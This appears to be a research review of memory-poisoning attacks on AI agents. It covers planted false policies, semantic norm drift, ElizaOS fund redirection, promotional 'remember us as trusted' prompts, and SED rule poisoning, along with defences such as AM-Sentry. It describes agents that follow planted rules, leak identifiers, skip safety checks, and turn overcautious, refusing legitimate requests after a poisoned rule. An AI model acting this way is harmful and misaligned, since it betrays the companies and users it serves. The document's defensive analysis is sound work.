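A model might not treat the $10,000 rule as an instruction. Kariyappa and Suh show that the same text can be an instruction or plain data depending on the task. In their example, someone emails to ask when a company will release its next model. The question is data if the user wants the agent to summarize new emails, but if the user wants it to answer them, the question implies an instruction to disclose the release date, which the system prompt forbids. Similarly, a memory entry about approval limits can be background when someone asks what the notes contain, but affect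 what the agent does when someone asks it to pay an invoice.

The entry is harder to recognise than the email because it contains no request. Kariyappa and Suh describe two kinds of instruction, directives, which request an action, and constraints, which limit what the model may do. "Invoices under $10,000 need no second approval" removes a limit, so it fits neither description well. OpenAI's 2024 rule that models should treat instructions embedded in untrusted text as information would not necessarily help, because the entry already appears to be information.

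This also limits what the benchmark scores show about policy claims. Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score on conflicts with tool output means that it followed none of the embedded instructions in those scenarios, but does not show that it would question a false approval limit stated as a fact. Tests by Fei and colleagues suggest that the difference between instructions and stated facts matters, because the models writing the compaction summaries flagged nearly all planted commands but seldom flagged a false account number stated as data.

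## Why models follow a rule they have not verified

When a false rule is the only rule in the context, the instruction hierarchy does not stop an agent from acting on it. The accounts agent could still ask finance before paying the $8,200 invoice, but agents in its position often act without checking. Even when Zhan and colleagues stated that a memory came from a source without authority, agents carried out 40.5% of the forbidden requests.

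A model might follow an unverified policy for three reasons. It may lack the information it would need to doubt the claim. Training for helpfulness may have rewarded it for meeting whatever requirements the context states. Or deferring to stated policies may be a sensible habit, because most of them are real. All three could apply in the same case, but they suggest different remedies. If the model only lacks information, giving it access to the company's policy register should solve the problem. If training is the cause, the model might not consult the register even when it has access.

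An experiment could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time.

| Explanation | What to change | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Add the real policy, or a tool that can look it up | The agent stops following the false rule |
| Training for helpfulness | Keep the rule and its source, but change whether the rule helps or blocks the user's request | The agent follows helpful rules much more often |
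| Sensible deference | Change how reliable the source is, or how much a mistake would cost | The agent checks more as reliability falls or the cost rises |

The available experiments cover only parts of this design, and most involve users' preferences or rules in prompts rather than company rules in memory.

### Missing information

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes user-approved actions that look appropriate but break company policy because the agent can't see the facts it needs to judge them. The missing fact might be a customer attribute or an earlier event in the session. The accounts agent is in this position when the real $5,000 limit is missing from its context.

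The agent may not learn of its mistake afterwards either. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes customer-service tools that carry out any correctly formatted call, including calls that company policy forbids. If an agent processes a request based on a user's unverified claim, the tool returns no error and the agent may report the task as complete. A payment tool of this kind would accept the $8,200 payment regardless of which limit was real.

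If agents follow a bad memory only because they lack information, they should stop once they have better evidence. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with memories of what users had believed or preferred. In one of its five tasks, a memory conflicts with verified evidence. For example, the user's favourite laptop may have worse specifications than another laptop. The study ran seven memory systems with two language models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

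Qwen3-8B, used with the memory system Mem0, was less accurate when Mem0 retrieved the conflicting memory, even if it also retrieved the evidence. The model answered correctly in 70% of cases when it received only the evidence, 36% when it received both, and 6% when it received only the memory. Mem0's retrieval determined which cases fell into each group, so the groups may differ in difficulty. The evidence-only group also contained just 3% of cases.

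Another memory system, A-Mem, gave Qwen3-8B both the evidence and the memory every time, but the model still answered only 26% of the questions correctly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 83% correctly with A-Mem but only 0.7% with SuperMemory, which usually failed to retrieve the evidence in the Qwen3-8B tests. This suggests that a capable model can often follow good evidence over a misleading memory if it receives the evidence.

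*Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) offers similar evidence for agents that can look things up. In its experiments, three versions of a model had a corrupted memory and access to an archive. All 34 correct answers came from runs in which the model consulted the archive. In one example, the original model copied the corrupted memory, while a version with further training checked the archive and corrected the error. The numbers are small, and they don't show why the models consulted the archive in some runs and not in others.

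A stored note can make an agent less likely to check. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had Claude models do 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking, and the agent wrote a note about the session. The researchers then loaded the note into new sessions with simulated high-stakes tasks. In some tasks, the files or records contained a reason to ask the user first, and in others, an optional check would reveal a problem.

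Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions less than 1% of the time without a note. With a note, the rate rose to 66–81% for Sonnet and 35–58% for Opus, depending on the kind of task. Missing information cannot explain the difference, since the information was available in both conditions. The user had waived confirmation for a minor chore, but the agents also skipped safety checks they could have run without interrupting anyone.

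### The procurement study of twelve models

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested how models behave when they can see a rule but something else in their context favours breaking it. Each of twelve models played a purchasing assistant in a company's Slack workspace, with a system prompt instructing it to find good value because budgets were tight. An employee then asked which of five suppliers should provide printer toner.

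Three suppliers had no ISO 14001 environmental management certificate and charged $2,800 to $3,100. The two certified suppliers charged $5,200 and $5,800, delivered more slowly and had worse reviews. A note in the system prompt, labelled as coming from the legal department, mentioned a state environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000. Okamoto and colleagues counted a recommendation of either certified supplier as compliance. They ran each condition 25 times per model and excluded answers that named no supplier.

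The note had three versions. The imperative version said that the regulation "now requires" certified suppliers. The informational version said only that the state had enacted a regulation covering purchases from uncertified suppliers and that the legal department wanted staff to be aware of it. The discretionary version added that following the regulation was not mandatory. Each version was paired with either no fine or one of three fines, ranging from an unlikely $2,400 to a likely $7,200.

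Across these twelve combinations, compliance ranged from 43.5% for GLM 4.7 Flash to 89.5% for GPT-OSS-120B. These figures overstate how often the models broke a binding rule, because in a third of the tests the models were told they could use any supplier.

With the imperative wording and no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Without a note about the regulation, no model chose a certified supplier more than 8% of the time. One sentence that the models could not verify made nearly all of them recommend a supplier that cost almost twice as much.

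Wording strongly affected whether some models complied. When the note mentioned no fine and said that the regulation "expects" companies to use certified suppliers, Grok 4.1 Fast complied every time. When the note said "recommends" instead, Grok complied 8% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B complied every time with either verb. Mentioning a small fine could also reduce compliance. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% when the imperative note added an unlikely $2,400 fine, then returned to 100% with a likely $7,200 fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a known effect in people, who may treat a fine as a price they can choose to pay.

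They then kept the informational wording and added competing messages. In one condition, the procurement director had pinned a note authorising the agent to use whichever supplier made most sense. In another, under a board policy, cost savings were the top priority and staff were to accept the risk of a fine when the expected fine was below the extra cost of complying. In a third, the employee claimed to be the department head and said they were approving an exception. The table shows compliance when no fine was mentioned.

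| Model | Imperative rule | Informational rule | With manager's exception | With board cost policy | With employee's claimed authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 96% | 38% | 39% | 9% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 96% | 36% | 4% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 12% | 0% | 19% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 81% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
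| MiniMax M2.7 | 100% | 77% | 24% | 8% | 13% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 96% | 72% | 60% | 0% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 71% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 32% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 19% | 29% | 9% | 4% |

Each figure comes from at most about 25 answers, so small differences are unreliable, but the overall pattern is clear. The employee's claim most closely resembles an unverified permission in memory, and it reduced compliance to between 0% and 24%. In ten of the twelve models, compliance was no higher than with the director's note, even though the employee offered no evidence of being the department head.

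Okamoto and colleagues write that claims of authority frequently triggered refusals, but their results give only limited support for this. With a small fine, GPT-OSS-120B complied 69% of the time despite the employee's claim, but seven models complied 8% of the time or less.

Missing information is a poor explanation for these failures. The context described the regulation as state law, which neither a department head nor a procurement director can normally waive. The informational note left some doubt about what the law required, but when the fine was large, even the board policy gave no reason to risk it. The researchers put the expected fine at about $5,760, well above the $2,400 saved by choosing the cheapest supplier. Five models still complied with the regulation no more than 4% of the time.

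The models also usually mentioned the rule when they broke it. Okamoto and colleagues had another model classify 6,743 answers that recommended an uncertified supplier, and 96% mentioned the regulation or its enforcement. In most of these, the model presented the choice as an exception or a trade-off, for example by arguing that the savings outweighed the fine. A company could therefore find many violations by reading the agent's explanations, but it would miss the other 4%.

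The study tests rules in prompts, not in stored memory. A recalled memory entry might have more or less influence than these notes, depending on where the harness puts it. Ten of the twelve models are open-weight, and none is from Anthropic.

### Training for helpfulness and sycophancy

Okamoto and colleagues suggest that training gives models two aims that can conflict, one to follow laws and social norms and another to obey users and reduce their costs. A message from a manager or an employee may strengthen the second aim enough to override the first. They call this "one candidate explanation" and did not test it directly. A direct test would compare the same model before and after training for helpfulness.

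The results with urgent requests fit this explanation. In one condition, the employee said the toner had to arrive quickly and the certified suppliers were too slow. The employee claimed no authority and gave no permission to ignore the regulation. With the informational wording and a small fine, no model complied with the regulation more than 9% of the time. So an agent may set a rule aside because it gets in the way of the task, even when no one has made a false policy claim.

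The models did not always do what would please the employee. When there was no fine and the employee mentioned only that the budget was tight, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash still chose certified suppliers every time. Nearly all the models also followed the imperative rule, even though it cost the company money. The training explanation fits these results better if training rewards meeting requirements stated in the context, whether or not they make the user's task easier.

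Follow-up messages support this broader version. After Grok 4.1 Fast had recommended an uncertified supplier, a general request to double-check never changed its answer. When the employee instead said, without offering proof, that the regulation required certification, the model switched in 95–100% of cases.

However, helpfulness training may affect different models differently. Neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training methods predicted which models would comply in the procurement study. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), which uses "memory" to mean facts a model learned in training, examined cases where those facts conflicted with the prompt. Training after the initial stage changed how much models relied on the prompt, but the direction of the change varied across model families.

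Sycophancy is a related tendency to agree with a user's views at the expense of accuracy. It can come from stored memory as well as the current conversation. Xiang and colleagues asked models factual questions with and without a memory of the user's mistaken belief. The user did not repeat the belief or ask the model to agree with it. When they added the memory, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and the share of its answers that followed the mistaken belief rose from 24.3% to 52.3%.

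Liang and colleagues found that memory can also make models too critical. They created notes from conversations in which users had been hurt by missed errors in their work and wanted rigorous feedback. With these notes, Claude Sonnet 5 claimed to find flaws in 64.5% of sound arguments, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 60.5%. Without notes, no model did so in more than 4% of cases. Notes from users who had asked for kindness made all five Claude models more likely to prefer the user's weaker poem. In both cases, the models applied a recorded preference to work it did not fit, so flattery alone can't explain the results.

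Agents may fail to distinguish a company rule from a user's preference if both appear in memory as statements of what someone wants. In another test by Liang and colleagues, a user asked for speed during a minor coding chore but never waived confirmation. The resulting notes recorded only that priority, but Sonnet 4.6 acted as if it had permission to proceed. Its rate of unsafe actions rose to between 51% and 57% on the tasks where it should have asked first.

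General instructions to be careful had mixed effects on memory-induced sycophancy. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only where appropriate. When the model had the full conversation history, this instruction improved its results by 31.6% on conflicts between memory and evidence. But it worsened results by 13–21% on tasks where the model was supposed to use the user's preferences. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered average performance by 10–28% across all four setups. The question gave the model no new evidence and often led it to replace a correct answer or repeat a wrong one.

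### Why deferring is usually right

Following stored rules often improves an agent's work. Kirchdorfer and colleagues tested this with an assistant that creates purchase requests for employees. They wrote nine documents for an imaginary company. Five contained a total of 11 purchasing rules, and the other four covered unrelated matters. In each of ten scenarios, the assistant had to create a correct request or refuse one that broke the rules. They ran every scenario four times with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

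| Company rules available to the agent | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| Passages found by searching the documents | 70% | 80% |
| Individual rules stored in organisational memory | 88% | 95% |

The percentages show how often the agent produced the outcome that company policy required. Without the rules, it often created requests that it should have refused. Document search helped, but it missed rules that applied to every purchase. For example, when an employee asked for notebooks without naming a cost centre, the organisational memory supplied the finance rule that required one, but document search missed the rule because it had little to do with notebooks.

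All the stored rules in this test came from the company's real policies, so deferring to them was correct. Most of the remaining errors were refusals of permitted requests, made because the agent deferred to a rule that the system had extracted with too broad a scope. The agent followed the faulty rule even though it blocked what the employee wanted, which fits deference better than a simple wish to please the user. The test used only ten invented scenarios, so the percentages are a rough guide to the benefit.

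Agents also have little choice but to rely on text for genuine rules. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes customer-service agents that see their company's rulebook only in the system prompt. They could not do this job if they needed independent proof of every rule before acting on it. The accounts agent has to decide when a rule needs checking, which depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

### When checking is worth the cost

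Suppose 98% of the approval rules in the accounts agent's memory are genuine. Suppose also that paying a valid invoice promptly is worth $50 to the company, wrongly paying the $8,200 invoice loses the full amount, and checking costs $5 and always gives the right answer.

Let p be the probability that the rule is genuine, B the benefit of a correct payment, L the loss from a wrong one and c the cost of the check. The expected values are

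Follow the rule: pB − (1 − p)L = 0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 8,200 = 49 − 164 = −$115

Check first: pB − c = 0.98 × 50 − 5 = $44.

Following the rule gives the right result 98 times out of 100 but loses $115 on average. Never paying would be better, at $0, though checking is better still. The benefit of a correct payment appears in both lines and cancels out, so checking wins whenever

(1 − p)L > c.

With these values, that means any possible loss above $250. For the $8,200 payment, skipping the check would make sense only if the agent were more than 99.94% sure that the rule was genuine.

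Assuming a loss of the full $8,200 is pessimistic, because an invoice can be valid even if the agent applied the wrong approval limit. If only one in ten such payments caused a complete loss, the average loss would be $820, still well above the $250 threshold. If the $5 check caught only half of the false rules, the threshold would rise to $500. A false entry can also affect many payments, so a single check might prevent losses on all of them.

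Even if 98% of all stored rules are genuine, the share could be lower among rules that remove an approval. Attackers choose which rules to plant, and a rule that permits large payments is more useful to them than one about invoice format. An agent that relied on the overall average would then check too rarely where the losses are greatest.

Models should therefore defer less as the stakes rise, but the agents in these experiments showed little sign of doing so. In tests by Liang and colleagues, a model rated the stakes of the original chores at a median of 2 out of 10 and those of the later tasks at 9, yet agents still carried the habit of acting without confirmation over to the later tasks. Okamoto and colleagues compared routine supplies with safety equipment in four models and found that compliance usually differed by no more than 8 percentage points. That comparison is weaker evidence,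 because an environmental certificate has little bearing on whether a hard hat protects its wearer.

The models did respond to costs stated in the prompt. With the informational wording, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time when a $2,400 fine was unlikely and 100% when a $7,200 fine was likely. Gemma 4 31B's compliance rose from 0% to 92%. A memory entry about approval limits seldom states the cost of a mistake, so the accounts agent would have to infer that an $8,200 payment justifies a $5 check.

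## What happens when a false rule displaces the real one

If the accounts agent pays the $8,200 invoice without checking, the payment looks normal. The amount is below the limit in the agent's memory, the company already uses the supplier, and the agent can cite the rule it followed. But the payment skips the second approval that the company's real policy requires, and if the invoice is fraudulent, the company has lost the money. The false entry stays in memory, so the agent and any others that share the memory can repeat the mistake. An investigator may later blame the model and leave the entry in place.

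### A false policy in a shared store

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied each of these consequences, using false policies that led agents to disclose data rather than make payments. They call the attack semantic norm drift. In their test system, one agent looks up policies, a second summarises what the policies require, and a third writes a report for executives. All three search the same document store, and each search returns three documents. After every session, the system saves the agents' outputs to that store.

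The store began with 90 genuine documents. The attacker could upload a document but had no access to the model, its instructions or the users' requests. In each test, the attacker added one document written like a compliance policy, which led the agents to include an identifier that did not belong in the report, such as a customer number or a patient's medical record number. The researchers prepared 70 of these documents, 50 about finance and 20 about health records. Some cited a regulation and named the identifier, while ten only described a procedure that implied it.

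Ahad and colleagues compared the system with and without the false document. Let D(T) be the share of the agents' outputs that disclose the identifier in session T. The effect of the document is

D_poisoned(T) − D_clean(T).

The agents disclosed the identifier as often with five of the 70 documents as without them. For the other 65, the average difference in disclosure rate at the start was 0.692 with gpt-oss-20b, the main model in the study. With four other small models, it ranged from 0.508 to 0.643.

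The agents treated the false documents as rules they had to follow. For 59 of the 65 documents, gpt-oss-20b cited the document in its written reasoning as its authority for including the identifier, and then included it. For the other six, it included the identifier without mentioning the document. Automated screening tools missed most of the documents.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how disclosures are counted. A text search found the forbidden field in 19.5% of outputs, whereas a language model acting as judge found it in 87.7%. Ahad and colleagues explain that many outputs conveyed the identifier without using its name. They may be right, but the main results appear to rest on the judge, since a search that found so few cases could hardly produce an average difference of 0.692. The 19.5% figure is the safer estimate of explicit disclosure.

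The 65 documents were also a selected group. To count as valid, a document had to increase disclosure, pass two of the screening tools and appear in the searches of at least two agents. The proportion of valid documents is therefore weak evidence of how often an arbitrary false policy would work.

Ahad and colleagues say that human readers could not tell the documents from real policies either. Three annotators rated the model-written documents for plausibility and for how concerning they looked, and the researchers kept those with a concern score of 2.5 or less. But on the printed scale, 1 means "highly concerning" and 5 means no concern, so this rule would have kept the suspicious documents. The scale is probably reversed by mistake, but the error weakens the evidence that the documents would fool a compliance officer.

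### How the effect lasts

Ahad and colleagues ran the 14 documents with the strongest effects on four models for 20 simulated sessions. They report that safety fell to 19.3% of its baseline within five sessions and was at the same level after 20. In 36 of the 56 combinations of document and model, every output disclosed the identifier by session five.

The baseline is not a clean system, though. The researchers define their safety ratio as

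(1 − D_poisoned(T)) / (1 − D_poisoned(0)),

which compares the poisoned system with its own first session. Suppose the agents disclose the identifier in two-thirds of outputs at the start. The safe share is then one-third, and 19.3% of that is about 6%, so disclosures rise from 67% to 94%. That is a serious deterioration, but much smaller than a fall from complete safety to 19.3%. The formula also gives no value when every output discloses the identifier from the start, as happened with about a third of the valid documents on gpt-oss-20b.

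Comparison with clean systems gives better evidence that the false document caused the decline. When the agents' ordinary outputs accumulated in a store without the document, the ratio rose slightly, to about 1.14. At session 20, disclosure was still 0.702 higher in the poisoned systems than in the clean ones. This is close to the 0.692 measured for gpt-oss-20b at the start across all 65 documents, although the figures cover different documents and models. Most of the harm may therefore occur as soon as the agents retrieve the document, with later sessions adding less than the headline figure suggests.

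Yang and colleagues found that agents can save new entries that repeat a planted claim, so deleting the false entry may not end its influence. If the accounts agent has already saved "paid $8,200 without second approval, in line with policy", that note remains as a precedent.

Ahad and colleagues saw something similar in three tests with health records. Gpt-oss-20b kept disclosing patient identifiers after they removed the false document. They attribute this to the clinical vocabulary that had accumulated in the store.

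The delay between planting a rule and acting on it also makes testing harder. In an article that Stuff republished from The Conversation, a researcher describes a study with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary that examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. The attacks included rewriting a policy, planting a trigger for later use, gradually shifting the agent's behaviour, and what the researchers call chain poisoning. Gradual shifts and planted triggers could escape tests that checked one step at a time, because the agent behaved normally until a later interaction.

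Some attacks also looked less suspicious at one stage than at the one before, and only later took full effect. A company could therefore conclude too early that nothing was wrong if it tested its accounts agent just after a suspicious invoice arrived, or took a quiet week as a sign of recovery. The article supports monitoring an agent over several sessions, but it gives no success rates, so how often delayed attacks succeed remains unknown from this source.

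### How it reaches other users and agents

An entry written once to a shared memory is available to every agent, which makes the memory useful but also spreads false rules. The consistency that Kirchdorfer and colleagues want from shared memory is then a disadvantage for the company, because every agent applies the same wrong rule.

In the semantic norm drift tests, a single upload usually affected more than one agent. With gpt-oss-20b, 33.8% of the valid documents led all three agents to disclose the identifier, and another 40% affected two. Four of five documents also had an effect on a system built with AutoGen, another framework for combining agents. This is some evidence that the problem is not specific to one framework, but five documents are too few to estimate a rate.

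The victim may have had no contact with the attacker. In the MINJA attack, Dong and colleagues relied on a memory bank that all users shared, so one user's questions could corrupt the answers another received. Atharv Singh Patlan and colleagues at Princeton University showed the same kind of spread with payments, using ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that can handle cryptocurrency. In *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, d’Oleire Uquillas recounts how they planted a false rule in an agent's memory, which made the agent send funds to an attacker. The rule persisted across sessions and across the platforms where people used the agent, and it affected a different user from the one who had introduced it.

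The permissions of the person who plants a false rule may matter less than those of the person whose request triggers it. For example, a supplier who cannot order payments from a company's accounts agent could plant a false limit in the agent's memory. If the agent recalls that limit while handling a request from a finance employee who can order payments, it applies the limit with the employee's permissions.

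### Why an investigation may blame the model

Suppose the company discovers the $8,200 payment and asks why the agent skipped the approval. If investigators look only at what the agent did, they may conclude that the model is unreliable and replace or retrain it, but the new model would then read the same false entry.

Ahad and colleagues tested whether automated tools would make this mistake. They ran three methods from earlier research, all designed to find which agent caused a failure, on 64 cases in which a false document had caused disclosure. The correct answer in all 64 cases was memory.

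| Method | Blamed memory | Blamed the model | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole log at once | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Searching the log by repeated halving | 0 | 64 | 0 |
| Reading the log step by step | 0 | 0 | 64 |

The paper's summary includes only the result in the second row and presents it as the attribution system's verdict in all 64 failures. The other two methods also did poorly, but one was right in half the cases and the other never attributed a failure outright to the model.

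The test also contained no cases in which the model really was at fault. A method that always answered "the model" would get the same score as the one in the second row, so the result cannot show whether the method was misled by these attacks or gives that answer to everything. The researchers compare it with an accuracy of 53.5% on ordinary failures and report a probability of 5.21 × 10⁻²², which is the chance that a method with that accuracy would be wrong 64 times in a row:

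(1 − 0.535)⁶⁴ ≈ 5.2 × 10⁻²².

But the 53.5% comes from a different task, and the calculation assumes 64 independent cases. Ahad and colleagues call the cases separate documents, yet they also break the number down into 25 from the screening tests, 14 from the repeated sessions and 25 from tests of defences. Their defence tests used only eight documents in 25 attack scenarios, so some documents probably count more than once. (A smaller discrepancy, between 510 screening checks in the summary and 508 in the results, makes no practical difference.)

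Ahad and colleagues go further, claiming to prove that auditing the model cannot prevent the mistake. Their theorem compares a system that has a false policy in memory with one that has a clean memory but a misaligned model, meaning one whose training gave it harmful tendencies. They argue that for any sequence of logs from the first system, the second could produce an identical one. They construct the second system on paper by replacing the false policy with harmless filler and adjusting the model so that it discloses the identifier equally often.

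The proof does not establish this. The researchers define a log as including the text each agent retrieved, so one log would contain a policy calling for customer numbers and the other filler. The logs match only if readers can't tell the two texts apart, which the proof assumes. It also assumes that filler keeps the policy's place in the search results if its embedding, the vector that represents its meaning, has the same length. But similarity search depends on an embedding's direction, and two embeddings of equal length can point in very different directions.

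A narrower version of the theorem is true. Someone who sees only the outputs and the screening results cannot be sure whether the cause was a false policy or a bad model, since both can produce the same report. This is much weaker than the limit in the Seattle example, where the stored text is identical in both histories. Here an investigator could run the model with a clean memory and check whether it still disclosed the identifier, which a misaligned model would do and a sound one would not. Ahad and colleagues made this comparison when they measured the effect of each document. The agent's reasoning would also help, since it cited the false policy for 59 of the 65 documents.

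Other research supports the view that memory attacks leave evidence. In *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, Leong (2026) studied agents that must call a tool to read their memory. A successful attack required the agent to recall a fact before sending an e-mail, a sequence that rarely appeared in sessions where no data leaked. This evidence would be missing if the harness loaded memory automatically. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) makes the more general point that a violation caused by memory can occur only after the agent retrieves a contaminating entry, so a monitor can look for the problem before the agent responds.

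*DriftGuard* (2026) aims to measure how much each retrieved memory contributed to a change in behaviour. The most direct way is to remove one entry, run the task again and see whether the behaviour changes. This takes only three extra runs with three entries, but it takes a lot of compute with hundreds. It can also miss a rule that appears in several entries, because removing any one of them leaves the others.

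Finding the entry that caused a payment still does not show that the rule was false. An investigator who reads "Finance policy: invoices under $10,000 need no second approval" might decide that the agent behaved correctly and close the case. The company would then wrongly believe there was no violation, and that mistake could be harder to correct than blaming the model.

### False rules that block legitimate work

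A false rule can also forbid something the organisation allows. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, demonstrated this on SED, a defence that learns its own security rules. After each task, a model judges whether the agent did something harmful. If so, the same model writes a rule to prevent a repeat, and the system stores the rule for later tasks.

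In simulated tasks in Slack, the workplace messaging service, the researchers hid an instruction in content the agent would read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and SED correctly judged this harmful. But SED often wrote a rule that treated adding or inviting people as unsafe in general, rather than a rule against taking such instructions from untrusted content.

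Before the attack, an agent running Nvidia's Nemotron completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people. After one attack, it completed 18 (36%). In a second batch of runs, it completed 52%. The agent refused at least one legitimate request in each of the ten poisoned runs in the first batch. It performed unrelated tasks as well as before and resisted the hidden instruction in all 60 later attempts, so a company that tested only whether SED blocked attacks would have found no failures.

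Further attacks did not broaden the rule, which persisted through ordinary use. As the agent handled more harmless tasks, its legitimate-action rate recovered to 60–65%, but it still had trouble with requests to add several people at once.

The attack works only if the agent first obeys the hidden instruction, because otherwise SED has no harmful action to learn from. Gpt-oss-120b was vulnerable, though the effects were weaker and more variable, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 resisted the instructions. Noor and Jiang also tried five ways of corrupting SED more directly, including false reports of harm in tool results and attempts to crowd useful rules out of memory, but all five failed. The weakness they found was in how SED generalised from a real attack. The models tested by Pan and colleagues similarly drew overly broad lessons from real experiences.

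SED could also make this mistake without an attacker. Its judge sometimes marked legitimate actions as harmful, such as adding an internal colleague or summarising a restricted channel for someone with permission to see it. Each false alarm could lead to another unnecessary rule. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happened.

They tested two ways to make the rules narrower. In one, the model also saw a similar but legitimate action when it wrote the rule. In the other, software and the model checked whether a new rule would block legitimate requests and, if so, had it rewritten. The figures are legitimate-action rates. For gpt-oss-120b, they cover only the two tasks the model completed reliably before the attack.

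| Condition | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 100% | 100% |
| After the attack | 52% | 44% |
| After the attack, with a legitimate example | 82% | 72% |
| After the attack, with a check for overly broad rules | 88% | 60% |

Both methods helped, but neither restored normal service. The agent still refused some of the user's own requests even when the stored rule correctly exempted them. In accounts payable, a defence of this kind might block payments to all new suppliers after one fraudulent invoice. That would cost less than paying a fraudster but could still delay a large amount of legitimate business.

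### Demonstrations and observed use

Most of the evidence about these consequences comes from researchers attacking systems they had set up themselves. The best evidence that outsiders try to plant lasting entries in real assistants comes from Microsoft (2026). Over 60 days, its security researchers examined links to AI assistants that appeared in e-mail traffic. They found that 31 companies had used a total of 50 different prompts to try to make assistants remember them favourably.

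The companies usually hid the prompt behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. Clicking the button opens an assistant with a message already filled in. The message asks for a summary of the page, but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future conversations. Because the text arrives as the user's own message, the assistant may give it the authority of a user rather than of a web page.

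An entry that names a company as a trusted source is an unverified claim about authority, even though it isn't a rule about payments. It could also affect more than that company's own articles. Microsoft points out that many of the websites have comment sections or forums, so an assistant that trusts the site might also trust text strangers post there.

All 31 companies that planted the prompts were real businesses rather than criminal groups, and one was a security vendor. Free software for adding such buttons makes the method easy to copy. Ahad and colleagues misread Microsoft's findings as evidence of 31 organisations caught in a cycle of retraining their models while the attack continues. Microsoft does not describe any of the 31 as victims.

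Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many assistants saved the prompts or gave worse advice because of them. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in its own Copilot. Its story of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier on a poisoned assistant's advice is hypothetical, as are its examples about investments and child safety.

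Cisco's MemoryTrap finding was a vulnerability that researchers reported in a real product, Claude Code, not an attack on customers. When Claude Code still kept user memories in the system prompt, a planted note could have the same authority as a developer's instruction. Anthropic later removed those memories from the prompt, which gave a false note less authority but did not correct it. The ElizaOS work likewise showed that a false rule could redirect funds, but it did not document a theft by criminals.

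None of this work identifies an organisation that lost money or disclosed data because a deployed agent followed a false policy from memory. The deletion of Summer Yue's e-mails did real damage, but the agent seems to have lost a genuine restriction rather than followed a false permission. Known cases may be scarce partly because such attacks are hard to carry out, since the false policy has to be saved, recalled and followed over genuine entries. Companies may also fail to recognise the attacks. Microsoft could search for promotional prompts because they sat in web links and contained words such as "remember" and "trusted source". A false approval limit in the small print of an invoice would contain no such words, and the resulting payments would look routine.

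## Ways to keep unverified rules from authorising actions

A company can stop the false $10,000 limit when the agent tries to save it, while it is stored, when the harness recalls it, or just before the agent pays. If these fail, the company can repair the memory so that the mistake does not recur. Any of these safeguards can also block payments that the company allows. The unauthorised-action rate means little without the legitimate-action rate, because an agent that refused every request would take no unauthorised actions.

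### Screening what the agent saves

Torres and colleagues built AM-Sentry to stop their GhostWriter attack on office assistants. It screens each entry before the assistant saves it, and companies can choose how strict the screen is. In the simplest version, a language model answers yes or no to whether the information will be useful later. In a more structured version, the model scores the entry from 0 to 1 for its usefulness (u), its reliability (r), its type (t) and its origin (o). Ordinary code then calculates an overall usefulness U and a vulnerability V:

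U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t × (1 − o)

The code admits the entry if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1.0, a workflow 0.7 and a fact 0. The origin score is 1.0 for the user and 0.2 for an untrusted e-mail.

Suppose the false approval limit arrives in an untrusted e-mail. If the model classifies it as an instruction, V is 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8 and the code rejects it. If the model classifies it as a workflow, V is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, just low enough to pass. If the model classifies it as a fact, V is 0 whoever sent it. If the model also rates the limit as essential for future tasks, U is at least 0.6, so the code would admit it as a workflow or a fact. The limit could reasonably be classified as any of the three types, so the outcome depends on which one the model chooses.

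The strictest version uses a seven-point checklist, including the entry's source, whether anyone can verify it and whether it contradicts other memories. The code rejects an entry outright if the model judges that it could change the agent's behaviour in a harmful way. Otherwise, the code combines the remaining scores, and a second model checks for signs that the text has manipulated the first model.

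Without a defence, the assistants saved about 98% of the planted claims. With the strictest version of the defence, assistants running on GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Gemini-2.5-Flash saved an average of 15% of the politely worded claims. Llama 3.1 8B handled the checklist badly and saved 77%. The structured version helped much less, and assistants running on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini still saved at least 70% of the claims.

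AM-Sentry can also screen entries when the assistant retrieves them. A model compares each entry with the current request and drops it if it is irrelevant, contradicts trusted information, or makes a claim that comes from an untrusted source and can't be verified. Without a defence, planted claims changed the assistant's behaviour in about 60% of cases. With this screen and the strictest saving rules, they did so in under 12% of cases on average, and in 20% with Llama.

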